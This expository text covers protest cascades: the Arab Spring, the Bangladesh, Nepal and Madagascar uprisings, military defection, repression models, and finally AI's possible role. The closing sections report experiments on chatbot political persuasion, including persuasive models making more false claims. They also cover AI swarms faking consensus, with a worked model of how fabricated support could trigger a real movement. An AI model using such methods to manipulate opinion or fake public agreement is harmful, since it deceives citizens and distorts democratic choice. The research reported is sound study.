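Personal ties stand out in both countries, as they did among the Freedom Summer volunteers, although some protesters may have formed these ties at the demonstrations. The table also gives little support for calling either event a Facebook revolution. Protesters used the internet more than other people did, but most got their news mainly from television, which may also have been better than the internet at creating common knowledge.

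When interviewers asked for the two main reasons citizens had protested, 77% of Tunisian protesters and 67% of Egyptian protesters mentioned the economy, while 50% and 29% mentioned civil and political freedom. These answers are a rough guide to the protesters' own motives, because the question was about citizens in general and people answered it months after the revolutions had succeeded. Some people who said they had marched may also not have done so.

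*Spontaneous Collective Action* (Steinert-Threlkeld 2017) examined how protest spread in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa over 14 months in 2010 and 2011. The study combined daily records of protests with Twitter messages whose location was known, and counted how many connections each user had. Steinert-Threlkeld found that changes in protest followed the activity of people at the edges of the network, who had few connections. The best-connected users, whose messages reached the largest audience, had no effect on the level of protest, and some of the evidence linked their efforts to fewer protests.

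One possible reason is similar to Lohmann's point about Leipzig, that known radicals reveal little by marching. A message from an ordinary acquaintance shows more about what ordinary people are willing to do. The police can also watch or arrest a few prominent users far more easily than thousands of obscure ones. However, Twitter users who shared their location were an unusual minority, and the study did not assign anyone to post. People at the edges may have been reporting plans that spread by word of mouth, in which case their messages would predict protest without causing much of it.

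### A network that changes during the revolt

People who protest together also get to know each other. Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer (2025), in *Modeling revolutions in networked societies*, included this effect in a simulation inspired by Tunisia. It has 100,000 discontented people with about ten contacts each, and 20,000 "oppressors" who catch some rebels and take them out of action for a time. The average number of people that one active rebel brings out in the next step is called σ. If each of ten contacts has a 10% chance of joining, σ is 1. Each outbreak dies away when σ is below 1, but rebellion can sustain itself when σ is above 1.

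With a fixed network, the share of active rebels rises gradually from zero as σ passes 1. If rebels with an active contact in common can form new, lasting ties, a tiny increase in σ instead takes the active share from almost nothing to between 20% and 40% of the population. In one run with σ at exactly 1, the share stayed between 0.1% and 1% for a while and then rose to about 40% within roughly 40 steps. When half of the new ties disappeared at each step, there was no jump.

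New ties also made the rebellion hard to reverse. When Aguilar-Velázquez and colleagues then lowered σ to represent rising fear, many people stayed active at levels of fear that would have prevented the uprising from starting. They suggest this could explain why repression after the Arab uprisings became harsher than before. The explanation fits Tunisia poorly, because the return to authoritarian rule there came a decade later and began with the suspension of an elected parliament.

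In the simulation, growing ties can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one, but Aguilar-Velázquez and colleagues did not fit it to protest records. They class Tunisia's change as abrupt because unions and parties took up the movement and built new connections, which they say happened after the popular uprising. Barrie's chronology contradicts that timing, since local union activists were shaping the slogans on the second day and the UGTT's strikes came before the largest crowds.

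### Hidden views, new demands and organisation

That simulation can't show whether Tunisians had been hiding opposition to Ben Ali, because everyone in it is discontented from the start. Barrie thinks threshold models are wrong to treat everyone in the crowd as a revolutionary who was waiting for enough others to join, since the Tunisian protests began with local and economic demands and became revolutionary along the way. Barrie found that the effect of a district's economic development on protest reversed as the uprising went on. People committed to democracy were no more likely than others to join at the beginning, but they were more likely to by the end. The share of words about democracy in tweets and news articles also rose.

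This is good evidence that the movement changed, but weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds. If committed democrats were more cautious or lived further from Sidi Bouzid, they would have joined late, which would produce Barrie's survey result even if nobody's views had changed. News articles could have mentioned democracy more often because journalists had become less afraid. Shamaileh's point that support for democracy was already high before 2011 favours the reading that views stayed the same.

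The effect of the shootings in Kasserine and Thala is harder to explain by hidden preferences, because the killings gave people a new reason to hate the government. Someone who was merely dissatisfied in December could have been furious by 10 January. Organisation also mattered. When a general strike is called, everyone knows the date on which others will act, and in Egypt more than two fifths of the protesters belonged to an association. Hidden opposition probably explains why so many people were available to join, but the killings and the strikes explain the timing better.

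Some of the opposition was already public before the Arab Spring. In 2008, Tunisian miners and their families protested for months around Gafsa, and riots broke out in the Egyptian textile town of Mahalla. Such open opposition is a difficulty for Kuran's theory, which emphasizes hidden discontent, and the difficulty is greater in more recent uprisings.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar

Protests brought down three governments in little more than a year. Journalists called all three protest movements "Gen Z" uprisings because many of the protesters were born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s.

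| | Bangladesh, 2024 | Nepal, 2025 | Madagascar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A 30% quota of government jobs for descendants of independence fighters | A ban on 26 social media platforms | Water and power cuts |
| First protests | June, with a mass uprising in July | 8 September | 25 September |
| Fall of the government | 5 August | 9 September | 14 October |
| Deaths | More than 1,000, perhaps 1,400 | 72 to 76 | About 22 |
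| Police and internal security forces | Fired on protesters | Fired on protesters | Used force against protesters |
| Army | Withdrew its support from the prime minister | Restored order and helped negotiate the transition | Joined the protesters and took power |
| Earlier open discontent | Protests in 2018; anger over prices and a rigged election | Online anger at politicians' wealth; votes for outsiders | Protests and an opposition boycott over the 2023 election |

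Students in Bangladesh began by demanding fair access to public jobs. Sheikh Hasina, prime minister since 2009, answered with curfews, arrests and gunfire. The Asia Research Institute's *Why “Gen Z” Protests Played Out Differently in Bangladesh and Nepal* (2026) argues that this response left no room for negotiation. Because people no longer trusted elections, removing Hasina came to seem the only realistic way to change policy. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, reports that Hasina fled to India once the army withdrew its support.

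Nepal's government fell in September 2025, a day after the first mass protest. The protests followed a ban, announced on 4 September, on platforms including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, which many families relied on to talk to relatives working abroad. Police killed 19 people on 8 September, and larger crowds came out the next day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned as arsonists attacked the parliament building and politicians' homes. By 12 September, the former chief justice Sushila Karki was interim prime minister (Staniland, 2025, *Why South Asia’s Regimes Keep Falling*).

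Young people in Madagascar followed Nepal's example. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government after four days of protests, but the crowds demanded that he resign too. On 11 October soldiers from an elite unit that had helped bring him to power in 2009 sided with the demonstrators. Rajoelina left the country, and the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became president.

Attempts to cut people off from each other seem to have backfired. CFR's *How Global Gen Z Protests Have Shocked and Transformed Governments* links the blackout in Bangladesh and the ban in Nepal to larger protests. A ban annoys millions of users at once, and each of them knows that the others have noticed it. It is therefore the kind of public event that Chwe thinks creates common knowledge, even though the government means it to prevent coordination. Nepalis also got around the ban with software that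 hides a user's location and printed flyers with scannable codes.

News and symbols of uprisings spread quickly between countries. A pirate flag from the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* appeared at protests in Indonesia, then in Nepal, Madagascar and Peru. But most governments facing such movements survived. Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill and replaced his cabinet in 2024 after police killed dozens of people. Indonesia's president dropped a housing allowance for members of parliament. GIGA notes that Nigerians debated online whether Nepal's example would set off new protests in Nigeria, but it did not.

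### Discontent in plain sight

Nepal is a poor fit for a theory of concealed opposition. It had free elections and opposition parties, and in 2022 voters in the capital elected Balendra Shah, a rapper with no party, as mayor. Khilji (2026), in *Gen Z Protests Across Asia Offer a Delicate but Renewed Democratic Order*, reports that hashtags mocking the luxurious lives of politicians' children spread for weeks before the ban. People who disliked the government could say so and see that many others agreed, yet the government's collapse still surprised people.

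Some Bangladeshis probably hid their views, because the government jailed opponents and used a harsh cybersecurity law against critics. Still, students had marched against the quota system in 2018, and the opposition had publicly rejected the January 2024 election. Malagasy people complained openly about electricity and water. In all three countries, observers could have known before the uprising that the government was unpopular.

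People couldn't know how many others would take to the streets on a given day, how the police would treat them, or whether the army would intervene. Granovetter's threshold model allows for a sudden jump in participation under these conditions, because a person's threshold for joining a riot can be high even if their opinion is no secret. These cases therefore count against the stronger claim that a sudden collapse requires preference falsification, but not against the threshold model.

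Staniland gives more weight to the weakness of the governments. Patronage and personal rule had hollowed out the ruling parties and state institutions, so few people were committed to defending them when a crisis came. The argument resembles Kotkin and Gross's account of the communist establishments in 1989, and it can explain why an unpopular government lasts for years until a crisis comes.

Syria's government collapsed almost as fast as Nepal's, though street protest played a much smaller part. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took most of Aleppo, the second-largest city, within days, then Hama and Homs, and entered Damascus on 8 December, by which time Assad had fled to Russia. Local fighters rose up in the south during the last days, and crowds celebrated once the outcome was clear. The government fell mainly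 because soldiers abandoned their posts, often without much of a fight. Assad's foreign backers could do little for him because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened his ally Hezbollah.

After 13 years of war, opposition to Assad was open. If anything was hidden, it was how few of his soldiers were still willing to die for him. Low pay and exhaustion had worn down their loyalty over several years, and each city that fell gave the remaining units another reason to leave. The army, rather than the public, seems to have gone through a cascade, much as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917. The comparison is limited because a soldier who expects to lose a battle may flee without changing his mind about politics.

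### Who governed afterwards

A crowd without leaders can remove a ruler, but someone outside it often takes power. In Nepal, more than 10,000 people voted for an interim leader on Discord, a chat platform, and chose Karki. CFR points out that even the channel's full membership of about 160,000 was a tiny fraction of the country's nearly 30 million people. The group could choose an interim prime minister because nobody else had an obvious claim to the post and the army was willing to negotiate.

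Tunisia held free elections ten months after Ben Ali fled and was a democracy for about a decade. President Kais Saied suspended the elected parliament in July 2021, later wrote a constitution that gave him more power, and won re-election in 2024 with most of his serious rivals in prison or barred from standing. Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood in 2012. The army removed him a year later after enormous protests against him that included people who had marched against Mubarak. *The Puzzle of Democratic Divergence*, by the political scientist Eva Bellin, describes the new order as more repressive in some ways than the old one. Libya split between rival governments in 2014 and was still divided at the end of 2025. In Syria, the rebel leader Ahmed al-Sharaa became interim president in January 2025.

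The military was also the main winner in Madagascar. Randrianirina promised elections within two years, but GIGA warned in early 2026 that a new president might not change how the country is run. In Bangladesh, the main winner was an established party. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which had governed before Hasina, won a large majority in February 2026, in an election in which Hasina's party could not stand. The student leaders' National Citizen Party won six seats and about 3% of the vote. The Asia Research Institute attributes the students' poor result to a lack of local networks and electoral experience, which they had not needed to organize mass protests.

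Nepal's protesters did better in elections. Shah joined a small existing party, the Rastriya Swatantra Party, which swept the election of 5 March 2026 and made him prime minister at 35. He ran against Oli in Oli's constituency and won nearly four times as many votes. The old Congress and Communist parties together still won 30% of the national vote.

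## How protest turns into loss of power

Nepal's government fell the day after the first mass protest, but most governments facing similar movements survived. To find out how often a public shift in allegiance removes a government from power, researchers have to count failed movements too, and those are easy to miss. Suppose 80 movements try to remove their governments and 20 succeed. If historians record every success but only 20 of the failures, the success rate will look like 50% instead of 25%.

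In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), one of the best-known studies of protest, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and concluded that the nonviolent ones were about twice as likely to succeed. Their data may omit many failed peaceful campaigns, because these attract less attention than failed wars. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

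Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such omissions matter, using a statistical model from the book that covers 134 campaigns. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make the advantage of nonviolence, which was only weakly significant to begin with, statistically insignificant. The advantage holds up better if the model leaves out campaign size, which may be the fairer test because Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolence works partly by attracting more people. Dworschak concludes that the statistical evidence is inconclusive.

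Cascades that never start leave little for historians to record. If every shopkeeper in Havel's example privately opposes the regime but waits for someone else to go first, no protest takes place. Researchers can therefore use protest data to study what tends to follow a large protest, but not how often hidden opposition produces one.

### Mass mobilisation since 1900

In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) asked whether mass protest has always had the same effect on dictatorships. For each year between 1900 and 2019, they checked whether each country that was not a democracy had become one by the next year. They counted a country as a democracy if it scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, using expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores political systems. They included protest campaigns that called for more democracy and drew at least 1,000 people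 in a year.

In simplified form, their model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + θ(t)M + controls.

Here p is the probability that an autocracy becomes a democracy in year t. M is 1 if a campaign is under way or ended within the past two years, and 0 otherwise. The controls are income, population and how long the country has been an autocracy. Earlier researchers estimated a single θ for the whole period, but Dahl and colleagues let it change from year to year. This improved a standard measure of the model's fit by 17 points. Letting the effect of any one control change instead improved it by less than five points.

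One study found no detectable link between mobilisation and democracy for most of the twentieth century. A clear positive link appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and then weakened, losing statistical significance by about 2014. The study repeated the analysis for two other outcomes, the removal of a leader and attempted coups.

| What became more likely after mass mobilisation | Before the early 1980s | Early 1980s to about 2010 | After about 2010 |
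|---|---|---|---|
| A transition to democracy | No detectable link | Yes | Link fades, and is undetectable by about 2014 |
| The leader losing power | Yes | Yes, but the link weakens | No detectable link |
| A coup attempt | Yes, after 1945 | Yes, until the mid-1990s | No detectable link |

Protests can topple a ruler without leading to democracy. In *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (allAfrica, 2026), the researchers Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl give the example of Ethiopia in 1974, where protests and strikes helped to overthrow Emperor Haile Selassie and a military dictatorship replaced him. Since the Arab Spring, rulers have more often stayed in power despite protests, and the article cites Belarus, Iran and Togo as examples.

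The rise and decline do not depend on a few famous cases. When Dahl and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen successes from the peak period as failures, they had to change more than 20 before the peak noticeably flattened. The later decline is less secure, since relabelling about ten failures after 2010 as successes would have substantially reduced it. The pattern also held when the researchers left out any one region, looked only at nonviolent campaigns, or counted smaller gains in democracy.

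The lack of a link after 2010 does not prove that protest has stopped working, because the estimate covers less than a decade and the data end before the uprisings in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. Dahl and colleagues also do not try to prove that protest caused the earlier transitions. Weak governments might attract protests but fall even without them, though the researchers see no reason why this bias would have come and gone.

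### Explanations that do not fit

Campaigns shrank during the decades when they were most often followed by democracy, and grew again after 2010. During those decades, campaigns also involved fewer social groups on average and coordinated leadership became rarer, though it became more common afterwards. These trends count against the common view that the movements themselves are to blame for their recent decline in success. Heavy reliance on social media might help to explain recent failures, but it can't explain why mobilisation so rarely led to democracy before 1980.

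Differences between countries don't explain the change in the success rate much better. In the 1980s and 1990s, autocracies with mass campaigns were on average poorer than those without, but in the 2010s they were richer. If wealth makes a country more ready for democracy, the success rate should have risen. Observed violent repression in autocracies with campaigns also fell, from an average of 0.63 in the 1980s to 0.45 in the 2010s on a scale from 0 to 1.

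Dahl and colleagues think the more likely explanation is what ruling elites stood to gain from reform and how foreign powers behaved. In the 1980s the United States pressed Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines, to hold an election, then withdrew its support as the opposition mobilised. Gorbachev's reforms weakened communist parties elsewhere, and some lenders made aid to African governments conditional on political reform. After 2001, Western governments worried more about terrorism and the stability of friendly autocracies, while China offered loans and diplomatic support without asking for democracy. These examples fit the timing, but the researchers did not test the explanation, and Rudolfsen and Dahl say nobody knows for certain why the successful period began or ended.

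### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite the *3.5% rule*, the claim that no government has survived once 3.5% of its population took part in a single peak event against it, such as a mass demonstration. In a country of ten million, that would be 350,000 people. Chenoweth proposed the rule in 2013, using the data from *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

According to a summary by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Chenoweth counted only the people visible at a campaign's largest event. A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. The goals were removing a government, ending an occupation or winning independence, so the rule may not apply to movements with other goals, such as a new climate policy.

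Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the rule as a tendency in past cases that does not guarantee future success. Bahrain's movement failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as numbers, and a movement often needs them before it can attract that many people.

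The people in these historical campaigns were not trying to reach 3.5%. A movement that aimed for it could perhaps use online publicity to gather enough people for one afternoon, without the organisation that earlier movements needed. Chenoweth also thinks that the people in the streets usually represent many more sympathisers, so the rule gives no reason to think that 3.5% of a country can defeat a government that everyone else supports.

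A record crowd may also be a result of a government's collapse rather than its cause. In a cascade, people join because the government already looks weak. Leipzig's largest demonstrations, for example, came after Honecker had resigned.

### Defection as a second cascade

Large crowds may matter mainly because they affect the people who carry out a government's orders. *Defection* occurs when soldiers, police or officials stop obeying or supporting the government they serve. An officer who refuses to fire on a crowd is fairly safe if the rest of the army refuses too, but could face execution if it doesn't. An officer who does fire could face trial if the government falls. Each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do, so officers have thresholds just as protesters do. They control far more force than the same number of civilians, so a cascade among a few hundred of them can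 decide the outcome.

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers in a coup want to end up on the winning side and to avoid a battle within the army, so they try to work out which side other officers will choose. Plotters often seize the broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won. The coup succeeds if enough officers believe the announcement and go along with it.

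Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model the cascade in the streets and the one inside the state together. They extend the global game of regime change by adding *adherents*, people who benefit from the regime and must decide whether to support or desert it. Let R be the share of opponents who rebel, E the share of adherents who stay loyal, and λ the importance of adherents relative to opponents. In a simple version, θ is the regime's strength without its adherents, and the regime survives if

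θ + λE > R.

An opponent rebels if the chance that the regime will fall is greater than cᵣ, the cost of rebelling. An adherent stays loyal if the chance that it will survive is greater than cₐ, the cost of loyalty. If people have only private signals, the reasoning from the earlier game applies to each group. A regime at the tipping point faces rebellion by a share 1 − cᵣ of its opponents and keeps the loyalty of a share 1 − cₐ of its adherents. The tipping point is therefore

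θ\* = 1 − cᵣ − λ(1 − cₐ).

Suppose that cᵣ is 0.4, λ is 0.5 and cₐ is 0.2. Then θ\* is 0.2, and a regime with a strength of 0.3 survives. If loyalty becomes riskier and cₐ rises to 0.6, θ\* rises to 0.4 and the same regime falls. Protest is no safer and citizens want the same things as before, but more of them rebel because they expect officers to desert, and the expected rebellion leads more officers to desert.

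The same feedback can protect a government. Harsher punishment for protesters raises cᵣ, which makes loyalty a safer choice for officers. Better pay for officers lowers cₐ, which discourages protesters. Tyson and Smith conclude that a regime can substitute one for the other. They also find that citizens and officers react equally strongly to public news, even if officers have much better private information. An officer may know that the government is strong, but still has to consider how less informed citizens will respond to a report that it is weak. A ruler therefore can't secure the army's loyalty just by privately reassuring its commanders.

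Protest can be such public news. In Casper and Tyson's *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014), citizens each know something about how vulnerable the leader is, and the size of a protest reflects their combined knowledge. That size is common knowledge among the elite, whose members respond to it more strongly than the information alone would justify. Casper and Tyson found that protests increased the risk of a coup more in countries with free media, where news of a protest is harder to suppress. Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (2018), add that foreign governments may be less willing to punish plotters who remove a leader facing mass protest.

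This signal may have become less important. Dahl and colleagues find that the link between mobilisation and coup attempts weakened from the 1960s and was undetectable by the mid-1990s. They suggest that armies became less willing to seize power after the Cold War, partly because foreign governments imposed stronger penalties. But refusing to defend a ruler is a different decision from staging a coup, and comparable data on defection end in 2013, too early to show whether defection has become rarer since the Arab Spring.

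### Repression in public and in secret

Governments can try to stop either cascade by punishing opponents, but open repression also reveals information. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a public that doesn't know whether activists have organised against the regime or whether their success would do more good than harm. If activists do organise, the regime can concede, repress them openly, or repress them secretly at extra cost. A public protest succeeds only if there are organised activists to lead it and the regime has not conceded.

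Open repression can encourage protest because it reveals that there are activists. But the regime is more willing to make concessions to activists whose demands would benefit the public, so repression also makes the public more suspicious of the activists. If people see neither repression nor concessions, they can't tell whether nothing has happened or the regime has hidden what it did.

Easier concealment can therefore make a regime look milder while it becomes harsher. Suppose activists organise in 50 months out of 100, and half of these groups have demands that would benefit the public. When the regime acts openly, it represses all the harmful groups and half of the beneficial ones. When it can hide its actions cheaply, it represses everyone. If it can do this in a fifth of the 50 months, there are 30 months of visible repression and ten of hidden repression. If it can do so in three fifths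 of them, visible repression falls to 15 months while hidden repression rises to 30. The total has risen from 40 to 45. (The numbers are an illustration and hold the activists' behaviour fixed.)

Titova and colleagues found a negative correlation between hidden and visible repression under Brazil's military regime, using the report of a later truth commission. They also estimated repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025 by combining observed cases with surveys about activists. Visible repression rose, as it did in other indices, but their estimate of total repression was close to its maximum throughout. This estimate is much less certain than the Brazilian evidence because it depends on Russians answering honestly and on their beliefs matching what the regime does.

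Hidden repression could also weaken one of Dahl and colleagues' conclusions. Their repression scores come from experts, who can rate only the repression they know about, so the lower scores of the 2010s might partly reflect better concealment. That would explain the whole pattern only if governments had also repressed movements less effectively between 1980 and 2010 than before, which nobody has shown. Even complete records of arrests and killings would leave out people who never organised because they feared punishment.

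Governments can also respond to protest by changing the political system themselves. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises research on 173 countries from 1900 to 2019. The chance that a country's rulers would lead a regime change was below 2% in a typical year, but between 3% and 5% in the year after mass mobilisation. Some of these rulers negotiated a move to democracy to avoid a revolution. Others staged a *self-coup*, in which a leader seizes extra powers while staying in office. Nonviolent movements preceded both changes that brought democracy and changes that did not, whereas violent movements preceded only the latter, perhaps because violence unites the elite and gives the leader an excuse.

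### When insiders decide

Crowds can turn against a ruler without removing him if the security forces hold together, as they did in Bahrain. Even prominent defections may not be enough. Dahl and colleagues note that senior figures abandoned President Nicolás Maduro's government during Venezuela's crisis in the late 2010s, but he stayed in office because the military remained loyal.

A public change of sides is not enough to remove a ruler, and it is not always necessary, because insiders can act without it. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that, of the dictators who had lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War, about two thirds were removed by members of their own governments or armies and about one in ten by a popular uprising. These categories understate the influence of crowds, because a general who removes an unpopular president during mass protests counts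 as an insider. But Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, found that only about 40% of coups took place within a four-year window of popular mobilisation, and 13% in the same calendar year.

The public can still affect what happens after a coup. Dahl and Gleditsch found that coups accompanied by popular mobilisation tended to move a country towards democracy, while successful coups without it tended to make a country more autocratic. In Portugal in 1974, officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted nearly half a century, mainly to end its colonial wars, and the largest crowds gathered only afterwards. Many people feared that the officers would install a Marxist dictatorship. Rallies the following year strengthened the moderate officers, and Portugal became a democracy.

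## What AI could change in a cascade

In Kuran's model, a cascade depends on what people privately want, what they expect others to do, and the rewards and punishments for taking a side. AI could affect all three. The best evidence concerns private preferences, because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Nature and Science each published a large study of political persuasion by chatbots in December 2025. The one in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports an experiment in which 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the statement with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. A control group had no conversation. The discussions lasted nine minutes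 on average and moved opinions by about nine points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or by 26 if they had disagreed at the start.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the Nature study by Lin and colleagues. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising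 on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

The chatbots in the Science study were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with facts, or apparent facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the most persuasive settings also produced more errors. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

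*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that later AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and short messages. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

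These effects fade. In the Science study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the Nature study about a third did. In the 2026 experiments, which followed people for longer, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. AI also persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, but the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

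A persuader would have to keep talking to people to maintain their new opinions for years, but starting a cascade might take much less conversation. If enough people took a public stand before their new opinions faded, more could join because so many others had, and the movement would no longer depend on the conversations that started it.

### From a changed answer to a public act

Participants in the experiments on opinions gave their answers privately to researchers, so the results don't show that anyone would take a public stand. A ten-point average shift on a scale also doesn't mean that ten people in every hundred changed sides, since some may have moved from 20 to 30 and remained opponents.

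In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a public act. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and had AI models encourage some of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

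The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, though comparing 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other could easily miss a moderate relationship. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The chatbot mainly changed the opinions of people who did not support the petition, but mainly got signatures from people who already did.

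The second group may matter more in a cascade. A persuader who gets sympathisers to act doesn't need to change what they privately want, and a country with much hidden opposition has many sympathisers. In Havel's example, they are the shopkeepers who already dislike the poster. But signing a petition in Britain carries almost no risk, and a conversation that persuades someone to sign one may not persuade a soldier to disobey an order.

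Reaching people is another obstacle. The researchers paid their participants, who had little reason to leave. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior researcher on both December studies, thinks it is difficult to get people to engage with a chatbot at all. If one adult in 20 had such a conversation and it made them 20 percentage points more likely to sign, only 1% of all adults would sign because of it.

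A conversation with a chatbot is private, like the sealed letters in the earlier example. A million people could change their minds in the same week and each think that nobody else had. A cascade could not start until they learned that others had changed their minds too.

### Synthetic consensus

Coordinated artificial accounts can produce a *synthetic consensus*, a false appearance of wide agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) argues that AI could make one far more convincing than earlier bots could. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat themselves, which gave them away. A group of AI agents, which the paper calls a swarm, could behave like many different people in many communities and adjust to how others respond. Readers who saw people from opposing camps apparently agreeing might then change their idea of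 what most people think.

The article is a policy essay with no new experiment. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms swarms could do to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments behave. They also cite Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI would remove some of the limits human operators faced, which is plausible but still a forecast.

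Experiments support one part of the argument, that a few false voices can change what readers think the public believes. University of Passau's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions* summarises work by Zerback and Töpfl (2021), who showed people news items with forged comments about subjects such as the poisoning of the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal. A few comments were enough to shift readers' estimates of public opinion. Only one of three kinds of advance warning reduced the effect, and only briefly. PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* describes another experiment, in which Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues manipulated the comments under a blog post so that most either accepted or rejected climate science. The change in perceived consensus affected readers'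 own attitudes.

Both experiments manipulated what people read in a study. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports an experiment on Facebook, where about a million American users saw posts from Color of Change, a racial justice organisation. The posts appeared with no comments, or with two supportive comments, two opposing ones, or one of each, all from real users. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the link by 15%, while supportive comments made little difference to either. In a separate survey, opposing comments made readers' attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7%.

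The Facebook experiment did not measure what users thought other people believed. Donati and Song attribute the results mainly to attention, because a comment that contradicts a post stands out more than one that agrees with it. If this applies more widely, artificial accounts may be better at weakening a movement than at making one look popular.

*Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) found some evidence of this among Twitter users who had taken part in the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. The study measured how closely the human users were connected at the peak of the protests in June and again in September. Groups with more exposure to bots in June lost more of the ties between their human members, especially if those members supported the movement. Exposure to bots was not random, so groups that attracted many bots may have been more likely to drift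 apart anyway. The software also classed 55% of the accounts at the centre of the network as bots, and may have mistaken some very active people for bots.

Other field evidence points to small effects. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that experimentally removing untrustworthy content from live Facebook and Instagram feeds did not measurably change beliefs, although small groups of heavy users could be an exception. According to Stanford's *Is that political post real*, very few of the deceptive political networks in another study attracted large audiences.

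None of these field studies measured whether artificial accounts change people's beliefs about what others think, so the only evidence for that step comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what people read. Fake support is easy to obtain. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that a NATO research centre bought more than 100,000 fake interactions for about 252 euros in 2025, and that four weeks later most platforms still had not removed the majority of them. But fake interactions can affect expectations only if people see them and believe they are real.

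A platform's owner doesn't need fake accounts to influence people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports an experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how an algorithm selected and ranked posts affected what participants came to believe. As in the Pittsburgh experiment, the choice of what to show people can matter even when everything they see is genuine.

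### How false support could start a real movement

Suppose that nobody openly opposes a government and the tipping point is 0.2. If people expect the opposition to have a share Sᵉ of the country's support, let the share willing to support it openly be

S = 2Sᵉ − 0.2,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. At an expected share of 0.2, exactly 20% are willing. At 0.1 nobody is, and at 0.6 everyone is. (The rule is an illustration, but it has the same equilibria as the third row of the table for Kuran's imaginary country.)

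If artificial accounts convince everyone that the opposition has 25% support, the rule gives 2 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.3, so 30% of the country would join. People don't all act at once, however. If a quarter of the population reconsiders each week, real support rises from zero to 7.5% after the first week, 13.1% after the second, 17.3% after the third and 20.5% after the fourth.

If someone then exposes the deception and people learn the true level of support, the result depends on when this happens.

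| Week | Real support if exposure comes after week 3 | Real support if exposure comes after week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 21.5% |
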